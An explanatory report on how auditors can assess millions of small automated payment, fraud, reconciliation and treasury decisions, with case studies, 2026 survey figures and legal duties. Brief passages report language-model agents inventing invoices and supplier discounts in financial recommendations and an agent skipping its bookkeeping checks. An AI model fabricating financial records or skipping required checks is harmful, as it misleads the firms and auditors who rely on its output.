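# Auditing large numbers of small automated decisions in financial systems

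## What the systems do and what an audit is

Banks, payment companies and the finance departments of ordinary businesses use software to handle money in very large numbers of small steps. The software picks a route for each card payment, declines purchases that look like theft, matches bank deposits to the sales they came from, and moves cash between a firm's own accounts. Each of these steps is an action, meaning one thing an automated system does to a payment, account or record. Most actions involve little money and finish in under a second, so no employee reviews them individually.

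Auditing means gathering evidence on whether work met a standard and reporting the result to people who did not do the work. Auditors developed their methods around human decisions. A clerk prepared a payment, a manager signed it, and months later an auditor could pull the paperwork and ask both of them for their reasons. Automated actions also leave records, often better ones, but nobody considered the individual payment when it was made, and there may be nobody to ask about it.

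### Four kinds of work

The example firm, a payment company invented to illustrate the scale, handles 2,000,000 payments a month for online shops. The payments average $40, so they total about $80 million a month.

Payment routing means choosing the path a payment takes. When a shopper pays $40 by card, the example firm can send the payment request through either of two acquirers, the banks that accept card payments on a shop's behalf. Software compares their fees and recent approval rates and picks one. A poor choice usually costs a few cents, though it can lose the sale if the chosen acquirer is down.

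The same payment also gets a fraud score, a number that estimates how likely it is that a thief is using the card. If the firm's cut-off is 0.90 and this payment scores 0.93, the software declines it. The shopper, who may well be the true cardholder, sees only that the payment was refused.

Reconciliation means matching two records of the same money. Two days after a $40.00 sale, the firm's bank statement shows a deposit of $39.10. Software pairs the two and books the missing 90 cents as a card fee. If the 90 cents was a partial refund, the books are slightly wrong, and the deposit is no longer on the list of unmatched deposits that a person might have checked.

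Treasury work is moving the firm's own cash between accounts so that each one holds enough. For example, at four in the afternoon, software transfers $80,000 from the account that receives card receipts to the account the firm uses to pay its shops.

Each payment at the example firm receives one routing choice, one fraud decision and one reconciliation match, and the treasury software makes about 1,000 moves a month. A real firm would not route or match a payment it had declined, but the example ignores this to keep the arithmetic simple. The total is 6,001,000 actions a month, or a little over two every second. Treasury moves are a tiny share of the actions but not of the money. If the month's $80 million moves between the firm's accounts just once, the average treasury move is $80,000, which is 2,000 times the average payment.

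### Rules, models and agents

The software behind these actions may be a fixed rule, a statistical model or an AI agent, and the evidence an auditor can get differs a good deal among the three.

A fixed rule is an instruction that a programmer wrote out in full, such as "match a deposit to a sale when the reference numbers agree and the amounts differ by less than $1." The same input gives the same output until someone edits the rule or the system around it. An auditor can read the rule and use a few well-chosen test cases to learn a lot about how it will handle other cases.

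Engineers fit a statistical model to past payments, including some that turned out to be fraud. The model then converts the features of a new payment (amount, country, time since the last purchase) into a score. Until someone refits it, the model will normally give the same score to the same input. But an auditor cannot tell from the code whether 0.93 was a sensible score for this shopper. To check the scores, the firm has to compare thousands of them with later fraud reports. A model can also become less accurate while its code stays the same, because thieves change their habits.

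An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to choose steps and carry them out with software tools. Given a list of unmatched deposits, an agent might search the firm's email for a payment note, query the bank, match two deposits to one invoice and post the entry. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, and a second run on the same deposits may go differently.

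*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) traces this shift from older automation, which follows code or a set strategy, to software that plans and acts under delegated authority. Its scope depends on what a system has the authority to do, not on how sophisticated the system is. A simple script with authority over a wallet may fall within it, while a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations does not. The same test is useful for auditors, because a six-line rule with access to the treasury account can lose more money than a sophisticated assistant that only writes drafts.

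In practice, firms combine these types. In *Beyond LLM Wrappers*, Kumar and Tanniru (2026) describe a system for questions such as which suppliers to pay this week. A language model interprets the question and explains the answer, but a solver, a program that computes the best schedule under stated limits, works out the payments from due dates, discounts and available cash. They use a solver because its results are repeatable, and a finance chief cannot approve a payment schedule that changes between runs when the data has not changed. They acknowledge that the solver can compute an exact answer to the wrong problem if the language model sets the problem up badly, so an auditor would need to test the setup.

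They also report that, across 15 deployments over about 11 months, systems relying on a single language-model agent produced fabricated or unsupported content in roughly 7–9% of financial recommendations, including invoices that did not exist and discounts that no supplier had offered. Checking each claim against structured records brought the rate below 1%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the comparison is observational and both authors work for Finteract AI, the company behind the system. Error rates for recommendations also do not carry over to reconciliation matches. Still, a 1% error rate would mean 20,000 wrong matches a month at the example firm, so a rate below 1% is not reassuring by itself.

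Regulated firms raised a related difficulty at three meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants thought traditional model validation, which examines how a model's inputs lead to its outputs, would not be sustainable as agents spread. Several wanted more weight on testing and monitoring the outcomes of whole systems. These firms would have to pay for stricter validation, so they have a financial reason to oppose it. Their technical point still seems right, because an auditor cannot predict what an agent will do by reading its instructions, as one can with a matching rule.

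### How far agents had reached by late 2026

The most informative figures come from the UK. On 26 October 2026 the central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, published their fourth survey on the subject, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results, gives these shares of the 105:

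| What firms reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents deployed for any purpose | 80% |
| Agents that execute actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Agents that initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes, including plans for the next year | at most 9% for any of them |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a lawyers' briefing, cautions that the results describe the firms that took part and not the whole sector. Agents were common in these firms, but agents that could start a payment were rare.

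Two of the survey's other findings matter more to an auditor than the adoption rate. DIGIT reports that only around half of the firms had ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI systems. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, against 24% for systems from outside suppliers. A firm without that understanding may be able to give an auditor only the supplier's own description of how a bought-in agent works.

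Global figures separate trials from established use, but in less detail. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in April 2026, found that 29% of industry respondents were piloting agents and another 23% were at a more mature stage. It also put adoption of any type of AI in fraud detection at 57%, but that figure combines pilots with routine use and does not measure agents separately.

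CIO Dive, a news site, cites much higher figures from a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit. In that report, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. These figures are hard to reconcile with 2% unless "autonomy" means different things in the two sources. If the Alliance's meaning includes acting within preset rules, the comparable UK figure is 46%, and the gap is much smaller.

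Industry claims need more care. TechRadar's *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain* puts agent use at 48% among UK financial executives, but its writer works for UiPath, which sells automation software, and does not name the survey behind the figure. *Agents of Change* (2026), from techUK, a trade body for technology companies, describes fraud detection by agents in live contact centres as production systems, not pilots. That may be true of the cases techUK collected, but they cannot show how common the practice is.

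Payments by AI agents had reached live tests by early 2026. Mastercard's Agent Pay service lets an AI agent pay on a customer's behalf. Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, reports the first Agent Pay transactions in Australia in January 2026, with a Commonwealth Bank debit card, and in New Zealand in February, with Westpac. On 2 March, Santander (2026) announced that it and Mastercard had completed Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The bank ran the test in a controlled environment with preset limits and permissions, but used its real payments infrastructure, and said this was not a commercial rollout. The announcement is the companies' own account of a product they hope to expand. One successful payment shows that the connection works, but it can't show how often such payments would go wrong.

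GoCardless (2026), which processes payments directly between bank accounts, claims to have collected the UK's first agent payment of that type, a recurring donation to the charity Trussell, in September 2026 while taking part in an FCA testing programme. GoCardless sells the checkout that handled the donation. A poll of 2,184 UK adults that it commissioned suggests that demand was thin, with 13% saying they were likely to let AI make a payment for them in the next year. More tests were planned, since Legal 500 mentions several agent-payment pilots among recent applications to the FCA's testing schemes.

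PYMNTS, a payments news site, also advised finance chiefs to automate reconciliation, approvals and payment investigations before giving agents independent authority to move money. A company like the example firm would therefore most likely still have used rules and statistical models for routing and fraud scoring in 2026, and would have tried agents first on unmatched deposits and fraud alerts. These agents would still need auditing, because an agent can put a false entry in the books without moving any money.

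### Who audits, and what they look for

Internal auditors work for the firm but report to its board, separately from the managers whose work they examine. They assess whether the firm's safeguards work and where the next failure might come from. The external auditor is an independent accounting firm that gives an opinion on the annual financial statements. A supervisor is a public authority, such as the FCA, that checks whether the firm obeys the rules, treats customers fairly and can withstand a breakdown.

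The same action can matter more to one of them than to another. When the fraud model wrongly declines a $40 purchase, it puts no false number in the accounts, so the external auditor has little reason to care. A supervisor may care a lot if the wrong refusals fall mostly on one group of customers. The misbooked 90 cents does put a false number in the accounts, so it matters more to the auditor than to the supervisor, at least until a shop complains that it is missing money.

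Auditing differs from monitoring. The people who run a system monitor it continuously so that they can step in when something breaks. Auditors are independent of the operation, test a defined period against a stated standard, and reach a conclusion that others can rely on. If the example firm's operations team sees on a screen that 97% of payments were approved today, as they were yesterday, it can tell that nothing has collapsed, but not whether the other 3% deserved refusal. Auditors use monitoring data, and they may also test whether anyone responds to the alerts.

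Much of an auditor's work concerns controls, which are procedures for preventing or catching errors, such as a manager's approval or an automatic match. Reconciliation is both a job the software does and a control over other jobs, because an unmatched deposit is often the first sign of missing money.

A deviation is a case in which a control did not work as the firm prescribed. It need not cause a loss. Suppose the example firm requires a second approval for any treasury move above $50,000, and the software sends $80,000 without one. This is a deviation even if the money reaches the right account and nobody loses anything. A control can also work as prescribed and still produce a wrong result, as it did for the honest shopper whose payment scored 0.93. With an agent, it can be unclear what the firm prescribed, since the firm may have given it a goal and some limits but no list of steps to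 compare with what it did.

Materiality is the size or kind of error that would matter to a reader of the financial statements. A single 90-cent error is immaterial to any company, but the same error on every payment at the example firm comes to $1.8 million a month, which could well be material. Because kind also counts, a small false entry that hides a breach of a loan agreement may matter more than a larger honest mistake.

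Sampling means examining some items to draw a conclusion about all of them. Suppose an auditor checks 100 of the month's 2,000,000 reconciliation matches and finds them all correct. If the selection method gave bad matches a fair chance of being picked, this is some evidence that bad matches are uncommon, but it does not show that there are none.

Even if the auditors of the example firm examined 1,000 actions every month, that would leave 6,000,000 that no person had ever looked at. The firm would need some other way to know whether those were right.

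## How small errors add up to serious harm

A wrong decline blocks a shopper's $40 purchase, and a bad match can put 90 cents in the wrong account. Errors of this size become serious in five ways. One fault can repeat across many actions. Errors can repeatedly affect the same people. A small action can have a large effect on one person. Later records can build on an earlier error. And many separate systems can react to the same event in the same way.

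Regulators' orders and company filings document three large cases, which involved an order router at Knight Capital, a fraud filter with three indicators at Bank of America and a mortgage calculation tool at Wells Fargo. None involved an AI agent. The evidence on agents comes from tests, and most of it concerns errors carried into later work.

### One fault, many errors

Suppose the example firm's fraud model wrongly declines one payment in a thousand. If the errors are independent of each other, the firm can expect about 2,000 a month, and the total will be between 1,900 and 2,100 in nearly every month.

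The errors may instead have a common cause, a single fault that produces many of them at once. Suppose the model makes no mistakes for 49 months, and then a bad software release makes it decline 100,000 good payments in the fiftieth. The average is still 2,000 errors a month, but the firm refuses $4 million of honest purchases in a single month, and an auditor who tests any of the earlier months finds nothing wrong.

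Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in 2012 from errors that shared a cause. The details come from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router split each customer order into a series of smaller orders and sent them to the market. Power Peg, an old piece of the router's code, counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

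In late July 2012 Knight installed new code, which reused a switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the new type of order arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled it correctly, but on the eighth the switch started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 for each order. The average loss was only about $115 a trade.

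Knight had several checks that might have limited the damage:

| Check | Why it did not stop the loss |
|---|---|
| Screening of customers' orders | It came before the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Cap on the price of an order | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, as these 212 did |
| $2 million limit on the account where the stray trades collected | Knight had not linked the limit to any automatic stop |
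| Screen showing the firm's positions | Staff had to watch it and know the limits from memory, and it lagged in heavy trading |
| 97 automatic e-mails before the market opened, with the words "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

The staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, but the switch then started Power Peg on those as well.

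Knight's own compliance reviewers had missed the gap. They listed the existing controls and confirmed they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself went wrong. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems generated price quotes from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send erroneous orders.

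An external reviewer could easily have made the same mistake. A test of the listed controls might have found no deviations, and a sample of July's trades would have shown no errors because the faulty code was not yet running. The SEC thought a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

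### Errors that fall on the same people

Suppose the example firm wrongly declines 2,000 payments in a month. If the errors affect 2,000 shoppers, each has one purchase refused and can probably use another card. If they affect 100 shoppers, each has 20 purchases refused and may be unable to use their card at any shop the firm serves. The number of errors and the total value of the declined payments, about $80,000, are the same in both cases.

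Chance alone would almost never produce the concentrated pattern. If 100,000 shoppers each make 20 payments a month, and every payment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrongly declined, about 1,980 shoppers will have at least one wrong decline, about 19 of them will have two, and in most months nobody will have three. Twenty wrong declines for one shopper therefore point to a lasting cause, such as a postcode or card type that the model treats as a sign of fraud.

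At Bank of America, the errors affected people who had lost their jobs. During the pandemic, the bank paid unemployment benefits on prepaid debit cards for 12 US states. When a cardholder reported a payment as unauthorised, the law required the bank to investigate. Until late September 2020, its staff could compare where the transaction took place with where the cardholder lived, look at cash-machine footage or contact the cardholder.

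According to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, the bank began putting claims through an automated filter on 28 September 2020. If a claim met any one of three indicators, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred, and the cardholder lost the claim. For most of the period, the bank also froze the account, so the cardholder could not use the benefits already on the card or receive new benefit payments into the account.

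The bank was responding to a surge of fraud, including false claims that criminals filed to get more money, according to the CFPB's *Federal regulators fine Bank of America $225 million over botched disbursement*. But it also had reason to expect mistakes. In an internal presentation from September 2020, the bank acknowledged that finding fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

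By June 2021 the bank had used the filter to reject about 188,000 claims from people the CFPB classed as wrongly refused. The order also refers to more than 100,000 cardholders whose claims met the filter's indicators. The two figures may not cover exactly the same group, but they show how much the number of claims can differ from the number of people. Cardholders went weeks or months without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car.

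Some of the harm came in batches. In about October 2020 the bank ran the filter over more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, then reversed the payments. It also discovered that a fault had left flagged accounts unfrozen between 4 October and 2 December, and it froze most of them on or around 17 December.

The filter replaced the investigation, which had been the bank's main check on wrong refusals. Customers could still complain, but that autumn prepaid cardholders waited over an hour on average to reach the division that took claims by phone. The bank generally sent Californians with frozen accounts to a state agency to prove their identity again, and in August that agency had been resolving 1% of its incoming calls. The number of complaints would therefore have been a poor measure of how often the filter was wrong.

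Testing whether the filter worked as designed would probably not have helped, because apart from the missed freezes, it did what the bank had designed it to do. The auditor would have had to investigate some of the refused claims from scratch and compare the answers.

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million and prohibited it from rejecting these claims or freezing these accounts based solely on an automated filter. The bank consented without admitting or denying the findings. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed a separate $125 million penalty and ordered the bank to compensate customers (OCC, 2022). Good Jobs First's *Violation Tracker Individual Record*, an entry in a database of corporate penalties, lists deficient risk management and controls among the grounds.

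### A small action with a large effect

Wells Fargo used a software tool to help decide whether borrowers in foreclosure qualified for a loan modification, meaning easier terms that might let them keep their homes. The tool overestimated the lawyers' fees on some accounts.

A pass-or-fail test can turn a small error into a refusal. Suppose a borrower qualifies for a loan only if total costs stay below $200,000. A borrower with costs of $199,800 should pass, but a fee miscalculation that adds $500, about 0.25% of the total, raises the figure to $200,300. The borrower is refused and may lose a house as a result.

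Wells Fargo found the error in an internal review, according to its August 2018 filing, quoted in McIntyre's (2018) *Wells Fargo Error Kicks 400 People Out Of Their Houses*. The error affected accounts in foreclosure between April 2010 and October 2015, when the filing says the bank corrected it. At the time of the filing, the bank counted 625 customers whom it had wrongly refused or failed to offer a modification, and about 400 foreclosures, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo says error cost more people their homes than first thought*.

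The figures rose after the bank expanded its review. In November, Fortune (2018) reported 870 wrong refusals and about 545 foreclosures. The review period now ran from March 2010 to the end of April 2018, when the bank introduced new controls. An auditor who had accepted the bank's first end date would have left out two and a half years of possible cases.

IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018) reports that the bank said there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures. The bank has a point, since some of the 545 borrowers who lost their homes after being wrongly refused easier terms might have lost them anyway, and nobody can say exactly how many. *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, by a law firm involved in other litigation against the bank, says $8 million was set aside for compensation, which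 would be about $9,200 each if shared equally among 870 people.

Any checks the bank ran on the tool before the internal review missed the error for more than five years. The public record gives little detail about those checks, but the fault was probably hard to see because it produced an average of about nine wrong refusals a month, and a wrong refusal would have looked much like a correct one. A reviewer who repeated the calculation with the tool's own fee figure would have reached the same answer, so finding the fault required checking the fee itself.

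### Errors that later records inherit

Bookkeeping software often reuses its own earlier output without checking it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes this problem in agents, where an early mistake, such as a wrong ID or a missing filter, stays in the material that later steps reuse. The results can then agree with one another and still be wrong.

Suppose the example firm has 500 sales of exactly $40 and 500 deposits to match them. The software pairs the first deposit with the second sale, the second deposit with the third sale, and so on. This leaves one sale and one deposit, both for $40, and a clerk may well pair them. The total is now right to the cent, but all 500 matches are wrong. The firm may find out only when a shopper disputes a payment and the firm takes the money back from the wrong shop. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent working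 through 20,000 invoice lines could shift every later decision onto the wrong record.

The best-known test of this problem in accounting is AccountingBench, which the AI vendor Penrose ran in 2025. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports the results. Penrose had language models close the books for a real software company using one year of its financial data, then compared their balances with a human accountant's. After the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1%, but the balances later diverged by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

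A model that added a 1% error every month, always in the same direction, would be off by about 12% after a year. The reported gap is larger, which fits Penrose's account that the models sometimes recorded transactions before they understood them, struggled to correct the entries and then introduced new errors. The comparison is rough, though, and the test covered one company and models that are now more than a year old.

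*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect support. It is another industry test, which Mercor built with Ramp, and it gave nine newer models 160 accounting tasks set in invented companies. The best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts. The results show that first errors remained common, but not how those errors grow, because each company was frozen at a single month-end.

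*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) comes closer, because its agents run a simulated company month after month. In one run, an agent used its tools only 11 times in 26 months and never closed the books. In month 27 it decided without looking anything up, relying on the previous month's cash balance of $37.4 million when it could have checked and found that the balance had fallen to $34.4 million. A single run doesn't establish how often this happens.

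*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, found that 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model, came from losing track of earlier work. The largest group of these were earlier mistakes that spread to later steps. The test covers data analysis rather than bookkeeping, and none of these three tests repeats Penrose's design with a real company's books. There is therefore fairly good evidence that models start with errors and pass them on, but the 15% figure still comes from one vendor's test.

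Checking against a conventional ledger may stop small errors from adding up. In *FinBalance* (2026), researchers calculated the correct balance sheet with fixed double-entry rules and told the model where its version differed. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points across three families of models. But smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at spotting inconsistencies in the documents, so a model can make the totals agree and still miss a suspect invoice.

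### Many systems reacting alike

Harm can also arise when every system works as its owner intended. PYMNTS argues that thousands of treasury agents with similar models, data and goals could move cash or cut their exposure to the same bank at the same time. If they all delayed payments to preserve cash, each company would be waiting for money the others were holding back.

Suppose 50 companies each keep $10 million at the same bank, and each has set its software to move the money if the bank's credit rating falls. A downgrade could then trigger $500 million in withdrawals within minutes. An auditor at any one of these companies would see a single transfer that followed policy. A supervisor who can see many companies' payments has a better chance of spotting the danger.

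Fixed rules would be enough to produce this result. Agents might add to the risk by settling on the same response without a common rule, but the evidence for that is thin. PYMNTS describes this danger as a possibility. Agents that could start a payment were still rare in the Bank of England's 2026 survey, so few systems could yet behave this way.

Evidence on whether models behave alike is mixed. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) found that every model family solved between 46% and 57% of the tasks within three attempts, and calls this consistent with a shared limitation. But similar scores do not prove that the models made the same mistakes on the same entries. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that used the same language model inside different software, and found that their accuracy on auditing tasks ranged from 15.92% to 46.77%. Companies that buy the same model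 may therefore have agents that behave differently. Neither study tested treasury agents responding to a shared shock.

### Choosing the unit of harm

Before counting errors, the auditor has to choose the unit of harm, which can be an action, a customer, a batch or a day. The table shows how much this choice matters for the 2,000 wrong declines, again assuming 100,000 shoppers who make 20 payments each.

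| Measure | One decline each for 2,000 shoppers | Twenty declines each for 100 shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments wrongly declined | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Value of wrong declines | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Share of shoppers affected | 2% | 0.1% |
| Shoppers with three or more wrong declines | 0 | 100 |

A count of payments shows no difference between the two patterns. A count of affected shoppers makes the concentrated pattern look 20 times better, even though those shoppers are much worse off. Only the last row identifies them, and it depends on a judgement that three refusals in a month are serious and one is not. The law sometimes limits the auditor's choice here, because certain legal tests depend on how significantly a decision affected one person.

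Counting individual actions makes sense when each error does about the same harm and the harms simply add up, as with 90-cent booking errors. For fraud declines and frozen accounts, counting affected customers is usually better. Wells Fargo's refusals should also be counted by customer, but in that case a single error is already serious.

A batch is the right unit to audit when one decision or software release affects many records. Bank of America reversed more than 11,000 payments because of a single choice to apply the filter to old claims. An auditor would learn more by asking who approved that choice, and on what evidence, than by treating the reversals as unrelated errors.

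A day is a suitable review period for harm that depends on a running total. If the example firm's software makes ten treasury moves of $80,000 to the same bank in one day, each may be within its limit while the firm's exposure to that bank grows by $800,000. Limits on totals address this risk. The period may need to be much shorter where software acts quickly, since Knight's loss took about 45 minutes.

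The auditor can use these units only if the firm's records include a customer identifier and a time for each decline, and the version of the software that took each action. Without the version number, the auditor cannot easily separate the 100,000 declines caused by one bad release from the ordinary errors around them.

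## Which legal duties reach small automated decisions

Whether a legal duty covers a small automated action usually depends on the action's size, type or effect. The test in US financial reporting is how much errors distort the accounts, in European data protection law it is how seriously a single decision affects a person, and for US bank accounts it is the type of error. The same wrong action can therefore meet only one of these tests.

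To compare the rules, suppose the example firm is listed in the US and handles payments by shoppers in the US, the EU and the UK. The SEC's market access rule, under which Knight Capital paid its penalty, applies to brokers, so it would not cover this firm.

### Errors in the accounts

A company listed in the US must publish financial statements without material errors. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) treats an error as material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable person. The bulletin gives the SEC staff's views and is not a binding rule, but the staff consider this test the same in substance as the one courts use in securities cases.

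Some companies and auditors had been treating errors below 5% of the relevant figure as immaterial. The staff accept 5% as a first step but not as the whole test. A smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast, conceals an unlawful transaction or raises managers' pay.

Suppose the example firm's reconciliation software mistakes a 90-cent refund for a card fee in 1% of its matches. Each time, the firm records 90 cents as its own cost when it should have charged that amount to a shop. The 20,000 errors a month add up to $18,000, or $216,000 a year. If the firm's true annual profit is $4 million, its accounts understate the profit by 5.4%. In a weak quarter with a true profit of $40,000, the $54,000 of errors would cause the firm to report a $14,000 loss.

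The staff tell companies to judge each error separately and then all of them together. Errors in opposite directions do not always cancel out. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its financial statements are misleading even when an equal overstatement of expenses leaves the profit correct. An auditor who checks only whether the reconciliation totals agree could miss these errors. Small errors can also recur for several years until together they become material.

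Listed companies have a separate duty to keep accurate books, and it has no materiality threshold. The books must reflect transactions "in reasonable detail", meaning the detail that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. According to the SEC staff, insignificant errors from systems or recurring processes will generally not breach this duty. A few scattered wrong 90-cent matches would therefore probably not breach it.

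An error is harder to defend once somebody has found it. The staff think a company is unlikely to be acting reasonably if it leaves an error uncorrected when correcting it would cost little and cause little delay. A firm can sometimes correct thousands of automated matches by changing one rule and rerunning the software. Managers who knowingly leave small errors in place to improve reported earnings may break the law even if the amounts are immaterial.

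Auditors also use materiality to plan their testing under their own professional standards. But neither duty covers a poor decision that leaves the books correct, such as wrongly declining a transaction or choosing the more expensive acquirer.

### Decisions that affect one person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

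Article 22 of the GDPR sets no minimum amount of money. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision may also be significant if its effects are prolonged or if it excludes people or discriminates against them.

By that standard, one declined $40 purchase is probably outside the rule, because the shopper can usually pay another way. Freezing an account that holds someone's wages is much more likely to be covered. Twenty wrong declines of the same shopper in a month are harder to classify, because Article 22 refers to "a decision" and gives no method for combining decisions that are each too minor to qualify.

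In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered where a decision begins. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

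The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It was concerned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects.

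If the example firm buys its fraud scores from a supplier and declines every payment that scores above 0.90, the supplier could be making the decision in the court's sense, provided the effect on the shopper is significant. This is an inference, because the SCHUFA case concerned a person's ability to pay, not fraud. But the judgment makes it risky to assume that Article 22 stops applying when one company calculates the score and another acts on it.

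Article 22 protects people, not companies. If a shop is a limited company and a bad match leaves it short of money, its owner has to rely on the contract with the payment firm or on some other law.

### The UK's amended rule

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The new articles apply to a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and is made with "no meaningful human involvement". A single $40 decline is therefore as unlikely to qualify in the UK as in the EU.

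The main change is that a firm can usually make a significant automated decision without relying on one of the three EU exceptions. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

Another restriction affects fraud work. Every firm needs a legal ground for using personal data. The 2025 Act added one called "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes such as preventing crime and does not require the firm to weigh its interests against the person's. But a firm that relies on this ground cannot make a significant decision by automation alone. If the example firm's software freezes accounts without human involvement, the firm needs another ground, such as the ordinary legitimate-interests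 ground, which does require that weighing.

The Act also requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess someone. A fraud score based on a shopper's history is an example. The rule might still apply if an employee approves every refusal the software proposes.

### Errors that a bank must investigate

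In the US, Regulation E requires banks to investigate certain types of error in debit card payments and other electronic transfers when a customer reports them. These include unauthorised transfers, transfers for the wrong amount and bookkeeping mistakes by the bank. There is no minimum value, so a customer can dispute an error of 90 cents.

The customer normally has 60 days to report an error after the bank sends the statement showing it. The bank then has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account within the first ten business days, and up to 90 days for some transfers, including many debit-card purchases. The bank must correct any error within one business day of finding it, or explain in writing if it finds none.

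Bank of America's filter failed to meet this duty because a match with one of its indicators could not replace an investigation. The regulation does not stop a bank from using software to help investigate, and an auditor could test whether the software considered the facts of each claim.

The duty to investigate normally begins when a customer reports an error, so it does little about errors that customers do not notice. It applies to accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, not to shops' accounts. It also excludes wrongly declined purchases, because no transfer took place. Credit cards have separate rules. Since the main duties fall on the institution that holds the customer's account, the example firm would more often supply evidence to a shopper's bank than run the investigation itself.

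Regulation E does not directly address a payment by an AI agent that had permission to buy one item and bought another, because it defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer receives no benefit. The definition generally excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card or password, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

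### US guidance on models

US bank supervisors look at how banks build and test the models behind their decisions. Their main guidance from 2011 was a letter known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced on 17 April 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the OCC issued the same guidance, and the OCC sent it to national banks with a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

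The guidance defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on such theory. A footnote also excludes generative AI (including language models) and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Under this definition, a bank's statistical fraud score would be a model. A payment router would probably be one if it estimated each acquirer's chance of approving a payment, but not if it always chose the lower fee. A rule that matches deposits within $1 of a sale would be outside the guidance, as would an agent that worked through the unmatched deposits. Bank of America's filter would probably have been outside it too, unless the bank used statistical analysis to choose the three indicators.

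For the models it covers, the guidance recommends comparing outputs with what later happened and monitoring for changes in performance. Independent experts should be able to challenge a model and have it changed. The supervisors also want banks to consider whether shared data or assumptions could make several models fail together. These principles still apply when a bank buys a model and the supplier will not disclose its code.

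Banks should give more attention to models with greater materiality. Unlike in accounting, materiality here combines the importance of a model's purpose with how much the bank's business depends on the model's output. A model that scores 2,000,000 payments could therefore be highly material even though the average declined payment is only $40.

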